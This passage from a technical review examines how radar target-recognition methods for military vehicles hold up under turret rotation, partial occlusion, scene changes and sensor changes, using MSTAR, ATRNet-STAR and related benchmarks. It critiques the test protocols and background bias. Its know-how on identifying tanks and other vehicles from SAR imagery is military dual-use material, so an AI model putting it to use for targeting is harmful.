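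Some of those matches must be coincidences. The hull of a T72 covers about 630 pixels at MSTAR's spacing, and 40 windows of three by three pixels can cover up to 360 of them. Even if the centres were placed at random over twice the hull's area, up to 29% would land in a window. Jones and Bhanu acknowledge that choosing the best shift can produce false matches. However, matched centres were also closer in brightness than unmatched pairs. For the T72, the standard deviation of the brightness difference was 5.9% for matched centres and 10.4% for the others, so many of the matches are probably real.

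### Recognition by voting

Jones and Bhanu's program recognises a vehicle from pairs of scattering centres. It builds a model of each vehicle at every degree of aspect. For each pair of strong centres in a model, it stores the vehicle, the aspect and the brightness of both centres in a table indexed by how far apart the centres are along and across the beam.

The program finds the strongest centres in a new image and looks up the separation of every pair. It also looks up the eight neighbouring separations, in case a centre has moved by a pixel. Each stored pair it finds counts as a vote for a vehicle, an aspect and a position in the chip, but only if the brightness of both centres is close enough to the model's and the vehicle is no more than five pixels from its expected position. The program then adds up the votes for each combination of vehicle, aspect and position, and chooses the vehicle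 with the highest total.

The limit on changes in brightness is 9%. The program measures brightness on a logarithmic scale, S = 100 + 10 log₁₀ P, where P is the strength of the echo, so the limit is looser than it sounds. When S is 100, a 9% change is nine decibels, so the echo can be almost eight times stronger or weaker and stay within the limit.

Pairs are useful because any single centre may be missing. A program that measured every position from the brightest spot would fail if that spot was on the turret and had moved. If n centres keep their positions and brightness, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, all of which vote for the right vehicle at the right aspect and position. Coincidental matches with other vehicles tend to give different aspects or positions, so their votes rarely build up for any one combination of vehicle, aspect and position.

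The method also needs no models of turned turrets, so the library doesn't grow with the number of turret positions.

When the program had to choose between the T72 and the ZSU23/4, it identified every test chip correctly, using anywhere from 14 to 40 centres. Guessing would have been right half the time. However, Jones and Bhanu tuned the program's settings by experiment and derived the brightness tolerance partly from the same images of straight and turned turrets. The perfect score therefore shows that enough of the image stays the same when the turret turns to make recognition possible, but it isn't an independent estimate of accuracy.

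A harder version of the test added the BRDM2 as a confuser and let the program answer "unknown" if the winner had too few votes. With the same threshold for both vehicles, the program recognised all 98 T72 chips and 92 of the 94 ZSU23/4 chips. It also misidentified 32 of the 254 BRDM2 chips (12.6%) as T72s.

### More turret positions

Jones and Bhanu tested other turret positions in simulation. They used XPATCH, a program that predicts radar echoes from a three-dimensional model, to produce images of three tanks with their turrets turned by 60° and 90°, and of a Scud missile launcher with its missile raised. An earlier version of the voting program, which used only the relative positions of the centres, correctly identified the vehicle in 93.1% of the 2,520 images.

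The size of the turret mattered more than the extra 30° of rotation. The program recognised the T80 in all 720 images. It recognised the T72 in 335 of 360 images with the turret turned 60° and in 327 at 90°. For the M1A1, which has a much larger turret, the figures were 300 and 305. Most errors occurred at aspects where few centres had kept their positions.

The task was easier with simulated images than with real ones. About 48% of the simulated centres stayed on the same pixel, almost three times the share in the MSTAR images, even though the simulated turrets had turned further. Part of the difference may come from alignment, since the simulated images share a known origin and the real ones don't. Still, the simple version of the program was good enough only for simulated images, and for real ones Jones and Bhanu had to use brightness as well and allow for one-pixel errors.

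In *Recognizing articulated objects and object articulation in SAR images*, Bhanu, Jones and Ahn (1998) also aimed to determine the position of the moved part, which could help an analyst tell where a tank is pointing its gun.

Paulson, Nolan and colleagues (2019), in *Articulation study for SAR ATR baseline algorithm*, used simulated images to study how articulation affects a template classifier. They asked how much training data the classifier needs to handle articulation, why some vehicles may need more than others, and which positions are hardest. Using real images would be impractical, because someone would have to fly past each vehicle again for every turret position. But since the training and test images were both simulated, they share the simulator's errors. If the simulator keeps too many bright spots in place when the turret turns, as XPATCH apparently did, the classifier will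 seem to need fewer turret positions in training than it does. The study also asked how to make synthetic results resemble measured ones.

Researchers can record real radar echoes without an aircraft by putting targets on a turntable. In *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR*, Balleri, Aouf and colleagues (2019) describe images of three scale models, a T-64, a T-72 and a BMP-1, each 1.5 to 1.7 m long. They varied the gun, the turret and the depression angle to make 24 sequences with a total of 1,728 images, an average of 72 per sequence, enough for one view every 5°. An earlier version, described in *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with Multiple Poses for ATR*, had 1,480 images of two tank models. It was made because some methods had classified MSTAR chips well even with the vehicles hidden, which suggested a bias in the data.

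The scale-model images differ from MSTAR images in wavelength and angular span. A quarter-scale model of a metal object reproduces the full-size object's echoes only if the wavelength is also a quarter as long. The turntable radar's average wavelength was about 1.9 cm, equivalent to nearly 8 cm for a full-size tank, compared with 3 cm for MSTAR. Each scale-model image also combines views across 20°, while an MSTAR image covers about 3°, so a spot that reflects strongly over only one or two degrees contributes much less to the scale-model image.

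Balleri and colleagues' suggested training and test sets differ in depression angle, background and, in most cases, configuration. This keeps a program from succeeding by recognising the background, but a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the turret alone. A researcher could isolate the turret by choosing other pairs of sequences, but few can do so because the data are under permanent embargo and access is restricted.

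### Are there real images of hidden vehicles?

When Jones and Bhanu did their work, no real SAR images of partly hidden vehicles were public. The MSTAR programme had some images of vehicles in revetments (protective earth banks) and partly behind walls, but had not released them. MSTAR's search module could use a vehicle's shadow to propose it as a candidate even when up to 30% of its length across the beam was hidden.

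Since then, one relevant set has become public. Lundberg, Ulander and colleagues released 24 images from CARABAS-II, a Swedish airborne radar, in *A challenge problem for detection of targets in foliage*. In 2002 the Swedish Defence Research Agency parked 25 military trucks and smaller terrain vehicles in northern Sweden in seven arrangements, six in pine forest and one on an open field. The public set has six images of each of four forest arrangements.

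These images can't replace the missing occlusion test, because the trees hardly hide the vehicles. CARABAS-II uses wavelengths of 3.3 to 15 m, which mostly pass through the canopy. The main problem is that large trunks also appear as bright objects. The resolution is about 2.5 m, so the largest truck, at 7.8 m by 2.5 m, covers roughly three cells by one. It is only a metre longer than the next type, which is less than half a cell. The test therefore measures whether a program can detect vehicles, mainly by comparing images taken before and after they moved, not whether it can identify each vehicle's type.

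In *Automatic target recognition in low resolution foliage penetrating SAR*, Vint, Anderson and colleagues (2021) applied convolutional networks to real images from foliage-penetrating radar. They enlarged the small training set with artificial images and added a rule for judging whether an answer was reliable. The difficulty was the coarse resolution of the images. A radar like MSTAR's, by contrast, produces a detailed image of whatever part of the vehicle the trees leave exposed.

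There still seems to be no public set of detailed images of military vehicles partly hidden behind trees or walls. The US Air Force's list of public data, *Available Data* (Sensor Data Management System), includes a set called "VHF Change Detection", but no title on the list mentions occlusion. Simulated collections may not fill the gap either. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that IRIS-SAR, a set of 63,900 simulated images, includes noise, clutter and shadows but not occlusion in complicated backgrounds.

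### Hiding part of a vehicle by deleting bright spots

The two researchers who developed the voting method had no real examples of occlusion, so they simulated it in separate experiments, also published in 2001. They altered the list of scattering centres without changing the image.

Suppose the list contains the 40 strongest centres and the aim is to hide 70% of them. The procedure deletes the 28 centres nearest one side of the vehicle, as if the tank had backed into a line of trees. It then adds 28 false centres of random brightness at random places within the vehicle's original area. These represent bright echoes from the trees and keep the total at 40. The researchers repeated this from the near side, the far side, and the two ends across the beam.

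The 12 remaining centres form 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs, only 8% of the original 780, but all 66 support the same vehicle, aspect and position.

| Share hidden | Centres left, of 40 | Pairs that still agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 780 |
| 50% | 20 | 190 |
| 60% | 16 | 120 |
| 70% | 12 | 66 |
| 80% | 8 | 28 |
| 90% | 4 | 6 |

Whether 66 votes are enough depends on how many votes a wrong answer can collect by chance. The earlier version of the program compared only relative positions, and chance contributed an estimated 180 votes if none of the 40 centres was genuine. The later version's checks on brightness and position removed nearly all of these chance votes, and the vote counts stayed just above the n(n − 1)/2 line.

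With 70% of the centres hidden, the program correctly named 3,410 of 3,420 test cases (99.7%) from four MSTAR vehicles (a BMP2, a BTR70, a T72 and a ZSU23/4). It also found the exact aspect in 98.7% of cases. With 20 or more centres, accuracy began to fall steeply somewhere between 60% and 75% occlusion. At the highest occlusion levels, accuracy was still about 50%, twice what guessing would give, but only because the program almost never confused the ZSU23/4 with the other three.

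### The limit set by other vehicles

A real system would also encounter vehicles that are not in its library, so the researchers tested the program with a BRDM2 that it had no model of. When 70% of the BRDM2's centres were also hidden, the program, using a minimum of 65 votes, still recognised 99.7% of the known vehicles and misidentified only six of the 243 BRDM2 chips.

But a confuser may stand in the open while the tank is under trees. With all its centres visible, the BRDM2 collected more votes by chance, and the researchers estimated that a safe minimum would be about 200. A known vehicle with half its centres hidden has 190 agreeing pairs, so this minimum limits recognition to about 50% occlusion. That figure is more useful for a fielded system than 70%, but it is based on a single confuser, and a vehicle more like one of the four in the library might require an even higher minimum.

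### What deletion leaves out

The main objection to this kind of test is that it simulates a tree or wall only by deleting bright spots. The simulated occlusion has no radar shadow, and the remaining bright spots keep their original brightness. In a real scene, echoes from branches can fall in the same resolution cell as the vehicle's echoes and strengthen or cancel them. Waves can also bounce between the vehicle and a wall or trunk, producing bright spots that depend on both.

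Foliage may also weaken an echo without blocking it. If leaves let through a third of the power in each direction, the echo comes back with a ninth of its usual power, a loss of about 9.5 decibels. That is just outside the voting program's limit for a centre with S = 100, so the program would reject the centre even though it still appears in the image.

Height also affects which parts of a vehicle are hidden. At a depression angle of 15°, a beam that just clears a 2.2 m high obstacle is 1.6 m above the ground when it reaches a tank 2.1 m behind the obstacle. Most of the near side of the hull is hidden, but the top of the turret is not. Deleting scattering centres in order from one side of a flat image doesn't reproduce this pattern.

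The researchers addressed part of the objection by simulating a T80 with another tank, unknown to the program, parked 2.1 m away alongside it. XPATCH calculated how each vehicle blocked the beam and how their echoes interacted. The earlier voting program recognised the T80 in 352 of 360 views (97.8%). It was right in 99.4% of views with the T80 nearer the radar and in 96.1% with the other tank in front. Most failures occurred when the other tank stood broadside directly between the T80 and the radar. This suggests that the method can work despite blocking and extra bright spots. But a tank, unlike a tree, is a solid object with a clear edge, and the other tank may have been low enough to leave the T80's turret in view, as in the example above.

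Another problem, which may be more serious for the 99.7% figure, is that the models and the altered test images both seem to come from the same MSTAR chips at 15°. If so, the surviving centres match the library perfectly, which would explain why the vote counts were never below n(n − 1)/2 and the aspect was almost always exact. In a new image of the same tank, some centres would have moved or changed in brightness even without a tree. The researchers checked part of this by adding random errors to the positions, and found that the program tolerated errors of about one pixel at up to 70% occlusion.

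In the real MSTAR images, about half of the 40 strongest scattering centres still matched in both position and brightness after the turret had turned. If half of the 12 centres left at 70% occlusion also failed to match, the remaining six would give only 15 agreeing pairs. In simulated images with turrets turned by 90° (or the Scud raised) and 30% of the centres deleted, the earlier program was 69.8% accurate using 20 centres. Without articulation, it had been almost perfect up to 60% occlusion using 40 centres. The later program did better on MSTAR vehicles with turned turrets and deleted centres, but it only had to choose between two vehicles.

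Simulation lets researchers control how much of a vehicle is hidden. They could hide exactly 10%, 20% or 70% of the centres, from each of four sides, and run 288,000 tests on simulated vehicles alone. A collection in a real forest would produce far fewer images, and nobody would know precisely how much of each vehicle was hidden. Simulated tests help show where and why a method fails, as the count of pairs does here. But they are a poor basis for predicting accuracy under trees, because hiding 70% of a list of bright spots doesn't correspond to any particular amount of foliage.

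### Black squares and neural networks

Later researchers simulate occlusion by altering the image itself, since a neural network normally takes pixels as input. In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues used the larger version of the ten-class standard test and set a randomly placed square in each test chip to zero. The squares measured 5, 10 or 15 pixels a side and fell within the central 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers put no such squares in the training chips, but they rotated some chips slightly and added noise to others.

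The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, on the standard test and on the test with the largest squares. HDANet, the paper's own network, learns to separate the vehicle from the ground and to produce similar features for altered copies of the same chip.

| Network | Standard test | With squares of 15 by 15 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| HDANet | 99.6% | 86.5% |
| ECCNet, background removed | 96.7% | 85.3% |
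| ECCNet | 98.7% | 84.0% |
| TDDA | 98.6% | 81.6% |
| A-ConvNets, background removed | 94.9% | 80.5% |
| MVGGNet | 98.3% | 79.9% |
| A-ConvNets | 98.1% | 74.8% |
| SNINet | 95.7% | 69.1% |

These are large losses for a small patch. A-ConvNets lost 23 points when the patch was a square 15 pixels (3 m) wide. If such a square is equally likely to land anywhere in the central area, it hides on average only 9% of a T72's hull and often misses the hull altogether.

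Part of the loss probably comes from the square itself, which is black, has sharp edges and can look like a piece of radar shadow in the wrong place. Results from the two versions of A-ConvNets support this. Removing the background beforehand lowered accuracy on the standard test, because it also removed the shadow and the clutter cues, but it raised accuracy by almost six points on images with squares. When the ground is already black, a square that misses the vehicle changes nothing. The version without background still lost 14 points when squares were added, so covering parts of the vehicle also seems to matter.

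HDANet's 86.5% and the voting program's 99.7% don't show which method works better on vehicles partly hidden by trees, because the tests differed. HDANet chose among ten classes and was tested on chips from a different depression angle than its training chips, while the voting program chose among four vehicles and was apparently tested on the same images it was trained on. The black squares in HDANet's test also removed echoes without adding any, whereas the voting test replaced each deleted centre with a false one.

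Li and colleagues concede that recognition remains difficult when much of the vehicle is hidden. They suggest combining several views, because what an obstacle hides depends on where the radar is. To test this in simulation, researchers would have to place the obstacle in three dimensions and work out what it blocks from each direction. Squares placed at random in each chip would make the task too easy, since a part hidden in one view would usually be visible in the next, even if the radar had barely moved.

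## What happens when the scene or the sensor changes?

The usual MSTAR tests never change the scene or the sensor alone. One radar took all the public images over open grass, in one band and one polarisation. The variant tests train mostly on vehicles in Alabama and test mostly on vehicles in Florida, but the vehicle changes along with the site, so either change could cause a loss of accuracy.

Some researchers have imitated a new scene by editing the chips. Shaya cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who swapped the clutter in MSTAR's test chips and saw accuracy fall to 50–60%. The edit breaks the link between a vehicle and its patch of field, but it keeps the vehicle's echoes, including those that bounced off the original ground and would change if the vehicle were moved to a new site.

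Two other collections come closer to a real change of scene. In the larger one, networks that scored 76–96% under familiar conditions scored 13–34% in new scenes. A change of band or polarisation lowered scores much less.

### Separate flights at 6°

In a 2004 paper, Schumacher and Rosenbach compared MSTAR with a dataset from QinetiQ, a British defence technology company. QinetiQ's training and test images came from separate flights, at a depression angle of 6°. Accuracy was about 79% on QinetiQ's nine classes and 87% on MSTAR's ten.

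The score should be lower if separate flights remove some of the help that a program gets from shared ground, but too much else differs for the eight-point gap to measure that effect. The vehicles are different, and having nine classes instead of ten should make the task slightly easier. Liu and colleagues describe QinetiQ's targets as off-centre and its clutter as stronger than MSTAR's. They count 4,006 images in the set, compared with 5,172 in the smaller version of the ten-class MSTAR test.

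The depression angle also matters. At 6°, a vehicle 2.3 m tall casts a shadow 22 m long, three times as long as at 17°. That shadow would run past the edge of most MSTAR chips, which are only 13 m from centre to edge. Low banks and hedges also block a beam more easily at 6°. However, QinetiQ's test didn't include MSTAR's two-degree change of angle between training and test.

Shaya says that Schumacher and his co-authors warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. Their comparison supports the warning, although it doesn't show which condition caused the gap. It also predates deep networks, so the gap could be larger or smaller for current programs.

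### A data set with five scenes

In 2025, China's National University of Defense Technology released ATRNet-STAR, the dataset used in the depression-angle experiments described earlier. Liu and colleagues published the journal version of the paper in 2026. The dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, from mini cars to buses and trucks. A drone flying at 120 to 400 m imaged them at four depression angles with a resolution of 12 to 15 cm, about twice as fine as MSTAR's.

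The radar worked in X band, like MSTAR's, and in Ku band, which has a shorter wavelength. A radar wave's electric field can point horizontally (H) or vertically (V). The radar recorded all four combinations of sent and received polarisation (HH, HV, VH and VV), whereas MSTAR has only HH.

The five scenes in ATRNet-STAR are a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. In the first three, buildings can put vehicles in shadow, and trees can overlap them in the image. At a depression angle of 60°, the top of a 10 m tree appears 17 m too close to the radar. The dataset therefore includes real occlusion, though of civilian vehicles. The worst cases are missing because the annotators couldn't label vehicles that were too heavily hidden.

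The usual figure of 194,324 includes each image twice, once in slant range and once in ground range. Shaya counts 97,375 images in ground range.

Liu and colleagues defined a standard split, which divides the images at random, and five extended splits that each change one condition. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt and SARATR-X, and the range across all eight networks they tested on magnitude images, which record only the strength of the echoes.

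| Split | Training | Test | Training images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | All eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random 70% | Remaining 30% | 68,091 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 76.4–96.4% |
| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 19,584 | 16.5% | 19.5% | 12.9–33.6% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 22,520 | 43.1% | 39.9% | 30.4–43.1% |
| Aspect angle | 0–60° | 60–360° | 18,636 | 21.1% | 26.4% | 14.9–29.0% |
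| Band | X | Ku | 27,711 | 88.4% | 89.2% | 65.7–89.2% |
| Polarisation | HH | HV, VH, VV | 24,361 | 83.1% | 84.6% | 53.6–84.6% |

The number of training images for the depression split is the sum of Shaya's counts at 15°. The benchmark's own table lists 24,361, which looks like a copying error because it is the same number as for polarisation.

The extended splits have far fewer training images than the standard one, but that can't explain most of the drop in scores on new scenes. Liu and colleagues also ran a 50-class test that adds MSTAR's ten vehicles and has similar conditions in training and test. ConvNeXt scored 81.6% on this test after training on 18,071 images, fewer than the scene split provides.

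The standard score is probably an inflated baseline, though. Each view of a vehicle exists in four polarisations. If the 70/30 split assigned every image independently, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one of a test image's three counterparts is in the training set, in which case the network would have trained on the same vehicle in the same spot, viewed from the same direction.

Changes of viewing angle reduce accuracy nearly as much as a change of scene. After training at 15°, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell to 63% at 30°, 45% at 45° and 21% at 60°. In the aspect split, every network did best between 300° and 360°, where the side of a left-right symmetrical vehicle facing the radar is a mirror image of the side in the training images.

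### Why band and polarisation cost less

Changing the radar's frequency band changes how echoes from neighbouring scattering centres combine. The wavelength is about 3.1 cm in X band and 2.1 cm in Ku band. Suppose one scattering centre is 1.55 cm farther from the radar than its neighbour, which adds 3.1 cm to the round trip. That is about one wavelength in X band, so the two echoes reinforce each other, but about one and a half wavelengths in Ku band, so they cancel.

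Changing the polarisation also changes which parts of a target appear bright. A flat plate facing the radar returns a horizontal wave as a horizontal wave, so it is bright in HH and dark in HV. Two plates that meet in a corner, with the fold tilted by 45°, turn the horizontal wave into a vertical one, so the corner is bright in HV and dark in HH.

ConvNeXt lost only 8 points when trained on X band and tested on Ku band, and 11 points in the opposite direction. SARATR-X scored 89% in both directions. Trained on HH polarisation, ConvNeXt scored 84.4% on VV and between 82% and 83% on the two mixed polarisations.

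These tests are easier than they sound because much else stays the same. Nearly every test image in the polarisation split has an HH counterpart in the training set, with the same vehicle in the same place and the same shadow and layover. The band split also uses the same scenes for training and testing, leaving out the city, which has only X-band images. The background could therefore help a network in both splits, but it would not help a system using a new radar in a new place. Nobody has published a background-only control for either split.

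The splits also test only some kinds of sensor change. Both bands use the same drone and the same bandwidth (1,200 MHz). Liu and colleagues have collected a small number of satellite images of the same vehicles for a later version, and they call the effect of resolution an important question that the current version does not answer.

Two further networks in the benchmark use complex images, which record phase (the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives) as well as strength. They were more sensitive to changes in the sensor. One of them, LDSF, fell from 88.2% on the standard split to 60.9% on the new band and 55.1% on the new polarisations. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to phase, which changes more than strength does. On new scenes, however, LDSF scored 29.7%, well above ConvNeXt's 16.5%.

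### Does the background cause the fall on new scenes?

Liu and colleagues blame the fall on background clutter, which networks trained on simple ground can't separate from the vehicle. Shaya tested this on the official scene split with the same kind of masks as on MSTAR. In both training and testing, the masks hid either an 80 by 80 pixel square centred on the vehicle or everything outside that square. A further control showed the network only the square's position, in case a vehicle's position in the chip revealed its type.

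| What the network sees | Training scenes | New scenes | Factory | City | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% | 23.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% | 32.5% | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Position only | 6.9% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

The figures for the training scenes come from chips that Shaya held back from training, and guessing among the 40 types would give 2.5%.

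On familiar scenes, the background alone is enough to identify three-quarters of the vehicles. On new scenes, it is only 1.7 points more accurate than the position of the square. The background also hurts recognition on new scenes, where hiding it raises accuracy by 8 points.

Suppose, for example, that a network adds up evidence from the vehicle and from the ground. For a van on sandstone, the vehicle contributes 3 points to "van" and the ground another 4, while the closest rival class gets 2 points from the vehicle and none from the ground. "Van" wins by 7 to 2. In the city, the ground's 4 points may go to the rival class, which then wins by 6 to 3, although the vehicle itself still looks more like the van.

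The layout of the training data encourages this. Each type has 384 sandstone images, exactly 12 directions × 4 depression angles × 2 bands × 4 polarisations, so each vehicle seems to have stood on a single sandstone spot. Eleven types also have 384 images on bare soil, presumably from one more spot. For the other 29, a network cannot learn from the training images which features belong to the vehicle and which to the place where it stood.

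The 8-point gain may have more than one cause, however. Shaya hid the background in both training and testing, so the network had to learn more from the vehicle and also had no background to mislead it in the test. Training on whole chips and hiding the background only in the test would help separate these effects.

The brightness scale could matter too. Shaya stretches each chip's contrast between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its visible pixels. If a bright wall fills more than 164 pixels, or 1% of a whole chip, it sets the top of the scale and makes the vehicle look darker. Hiding the wall restores the vehicle's contrast, even if the network never used the wall as a clue.

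### Most of the loss remains unexplained

Accuracy falls by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones with the whole chip, and by 64 points with the vehicle only. By this measure, the background outside the square accounts for about a seventh of the loss.

Background inside the square may cause some of the remaining loss of accuracy. The annotators' box around a vehicle typically measures 45 by 45 pixels, less than a third of the square's area, so the "vehicle only" chips include a good deal of ground and sometimes part of a building or tree. A tighter mask might recover more accuracy.

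Masking the background cannot correct changes in the vehicle's own echoes. A tree's echoes can overlap a car in the image and change its pixels, and a building's shadow can leave them empty. Masking helped least in woodland (4 points, against 8 in the city and 9 at the factory), as expected if the trees' echoes fall on the vehicles themselves.

The woodland scores need some caution because the woodland has only 11 of the 40 types, probably the same 11 that have extra training images on bare soil. A network shown only the position of the square scored 9.0% in the woodland, almost exactly one in eleven, the score it would get by always guessing one of those types. A bias towards guessing them could raise the other woodland scores too.

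Aspect angle may also contribute. The sandstone images show each vehicle every 30°, while the city images show it every 5°, so most city views lie between two training directions. This should lower accuracy in the city, because a few degrees of rotation can rearrange the bright spots. But the factory images are also 30° apart, and Shaya's network was only slightly more accurate on them than on the city images. Either the factory views don't line up with the training views, or the gaps in aspect matter less than the change of surroundings.

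The 96.8% on the training scenes is also inflated, for the same reason as the standard score. Shaya took the held-back chips from the training set, and the chips that remained usually included the same view in another polarisation. A fairer baseline, using new spots in the same scenes, would probably be lower. Some of the 74-point gap would then be due to moving a vehicle a short distance across the same field.

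Results from the official benchmark also suggest that separating the vehicle from its surroundings helps, but not enough. HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as well as classify it, scored 33.6% on new scenes, the best of the ten networks, although it trailed ConvNeXt by 7 points on the standard split. In woodland it scored 27.6%, while the other magnitude-image networks scored between 2% and 7%.

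Liu and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle and name its type. In woodland, SARATR-X scored 2.7% as a classifier but 25.2% as a detector. The two scores aren't on the same scale, because the first is the share of vehicles named correctly and the second is an average precision. Still, detectors learn from boxes that mark where each vehicle is, information that classifiers don't get.

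The scene test has 77,791 images but only three new scenes. Shaya's repeated runs differed by less than a point, which indicates how stable the score is in those three scenes but is little help in predicting the score in a fourth.

### Does training on more radar images solve it?

In Shaya's test, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole chips from new scenes, 6 points lower than ConvNeXt, even though its earlier training on radar images might be expected to help. Hiding the background raised its score to 26.1%, and showing only the background gave 6.0%.

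The official benchmark has the opposite order, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and ConvNeXt at 16.5%. Shaya concludes that the ranking depends on how each network is trained. ConvNeXt's score differs by 6 points between the two studies, about the same as the gap between the two networks in Shaya's study. The difference between studies is far greater in woodland, where ConvNeXt scores 4.2% in the benchmark and 20.0% in Shaya's runs. Neither study supports choosing one network over the other for use in new places.

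A more consistent finding is that SARATR-X uses the background more than ConvNeXt does when the scene is familiar. On ATRNet-STAR's standard split, SARATR-X identified 67.5% of the vehicles from the background alone, compared with 63.3% for ConvNeXt. It also identified more vehicles this way on MSTAR.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report that a successor, *SARATR-X-v2*, has since reached 98.4% on ATRNet-STAR. They froze the network after its initial training and fitted only a simple final layer to a few labelled examples. But the initial training used 68,091 unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR, as many as the standard split's training set contains, and these cover all five scenes. The score is impressive for so few labels, but the network was tested on places that were already in its training images.

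### From simulated to measured images

Training on simulated images and testing on measured ones changes both the scene and the sensor, because a program computes the echoes of the vehicle and the ground. The two experiments of this kind described earlier used the same measured MSTAR chips, but Banas and colleagues reached a median of 47.7%, against 87% for Camus and colleagues.

Much of the gap probably comes from how many conditions the simulated images covered. Camus and colleagues varied the clutter at random and had at least 2,160 images per class, while Banas and colleagues had 50. Chance may also play a part, since Rainey and colleagues' 50 otherwise identical networks differed by up to 17 points on real chips near the training angles.

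The 87% is in one respect better evidence of vehicle recognition than the usual 99%. Because the clutter varied randomly in training, the networks couldn't learn to identify the T72 by the patch of Alabama field where it stood, so they had to rely on the vehicle and its shadow. The 12-point gap between the scores reflects the loss of that background clue, as well as errors in the simulation and differences between the 3D models and the real vehicles.

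The SAMPLE data set allows a cleaner test because it pairs measured MSTAR images with simulated images made to match them. A researcher can train on one type of image and test on the other without also changing the vehicle. Liu and colleagues count 2,690 images in the set and say that simulated images in general differ from measured ones in clutter, speckle and how the target scatters the beam. Yang and colleagues consider the difference large enough to use SAMPLE to test how well a network performs on unfamiliar data.

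## Can published scores under extended conditions be compared?

Two scores are comparable if both programs were trained on the same chips, had the same possible outputs and were tested in the same way. Published extended tests often differ in at least one of these respects, even when they share a name. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found more than 33 kinds of extended test on MSTAR alone and concluded that this variety prevents direct comparison of most methods. In their survey, they compare methods only on tests used in many papers.

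### One label, several tests

Many papers number their extended operating conditions (EOCs), but the numbers don't refer to a shared list.

| Paper | Label | What the test contains |
|---|---|---|
| *EMC2A-Net* | EOC-1 | A larger change of depression angle |
| *EMC2A-Net* | EOC-2 | Different versions of a vehicle |
| Fu and colleagues | EOC-1 | Three types at 15°, 30° and 45° |
| Fu and colleagues | EOC-2 | Four types at 30° |
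| Fu and colleagues | EOC-3 | Two new BMP2s and five new T72s |
| Fu and colleagues | EOC-4 | All ten types at 15°, with artificial noise |
| Xiong and colleagues | EOC-D | Four types at 30° |
| Xiong and colleagues | EOC-C | Five T72s, including A64 |
| Xiong and colleagues | EOC-V | Two new BMP2s and five new T72s |

Three of the five extended tests that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list as the most common edit the 15° chips of the standard test by adding noise, hiding part of the vehicle or coarsening the resolution. The vehicle and the ground under it are therefore the same as in training. In the noise test, the noise ranges from a tenth of the signal's power to ten times that power, so an accuracy "under noise" means little without the noise level.

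The word "standard" also has different meanings. On ATRNet-STAR it means a random split of the images rather than a small change of angle between training and test images. *ProSR* (2026), which sharpens low-resolution radar images, reports MSTAR accuracies on an 80/20 split. A classifier trained on the original sharp images scored 98.2% on sharp test images and 88.4% on the sharpened ones. Although the first figure resembles a standard score, a random 80/20 split would put neighbouring views of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets.

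Errors in the descriptions add to the confusion. The survey's list for the common ten-class test has only nine vehicles because it omits the BRDM2, and it calls number 812 a BMP2 when it is a T72. In Xiong and colleagues' description of the standard test, the chip counts at 17° and 15° appear to be swapped for three vehicles. These are probably clerical errors, but a reader who wants to repeat the experiment can't be sure.

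### What a fall in accuracy means

If a program scores 99% on the standard test and 96% on an extended one, its accuracy falls by three points but its error rate quadruples, from 1% to 4%. A three-point fall from 90% to 87% raises the error rate by only 30%, from 10% to 13%.

The ratio of error rates better shows how sensitive the program is to the change. The difference in percentage points is more useful to an analyst who has to correct the mistakes, because both falls add 30 wrong answers per thousand chips. Ratios are unstable when accuracy is near 100%. On the smaller standard test, going from two errors to eight is a fourfold increase but involves only six chips out of 2,425.

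Scores also depend on how many answers the program can choose from. With k equally likely classes, guessing is right 1/k of the time. An accuracy a can be rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

After correction for chance, the average accuracy of 57% that Shaya measured at a 15° angle gap becomes 0.56 with 40 classes, but it would be only 0.36 with three. The correction narrows some gaps between data sets without closing them. The median accuracy at 45° in the three-class MSTAR test (74%) becomes 0.62, while the 41% for a network trained at 15° and tested at 45° on ATRNet-STAR becomes 0.39. The difference shrinks from 33 points to 0.23.

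Here k must be the number of answers the program can give, not the number of types in the test. The correction also treats all wrong answers as equally likely, although a T72 is easier to mistake for a T62 than for a truck. And it can't fix the configuration test, which a program can pass by always answering "T72".

### One network for every test

Researchers usually train a separate network for each extended test. For the four-class test at 30°, the network is trained only on the four types in the test, so it can't mistake an anti-aircraft gun for a bulldozer. *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition* (2023) proposes a "once-for-all" protocol instead. One network is trained on all ten types at 17° and then used for every test, with no further training and with all ten types as possible answers.

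The protocol has three tests. The first is in effect the smaller version of the standard test. The second uses the same 3,203 test chips as the larger version, but the network has trained on only one BMP2 and one T72, so four of the test vehicles are new to it. The same chips can serve as a standard test or a test of variants, depending on the network's training data. The third is the mixture of 15°, 30° and 45° chips on which Yang and colleagues' networks scored at most about 72%.

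The second test hides much of the difficulty with new vehicles, because it contains all 2,425 chips of the first. The paper's best design averaged 98.22% on the first test and 96.22% on the second. Its accuracy on the 778 chips of the four new vehicles must therefore be

(3,203 × 0.9622 − 2,425 × 0.9822) / 778 ≈ 0.90.

The overall score falls by two points because the error rate is 10% on unfamiliar BMP2s and T72s, compared with less than 2% on the familiar chips.

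Xiong and colleagues adopted the once-for-all idea but changed the tests, so the name "once-for-all" also covers more than one protocol now. They trained each network on the ten types, then ran the standard test and their three extended tests, listed above. The table gives ten-run averages for five of their ten methods. The last two columns are from a second protocol, in which the network trains on only a quarter of the aspect angles.

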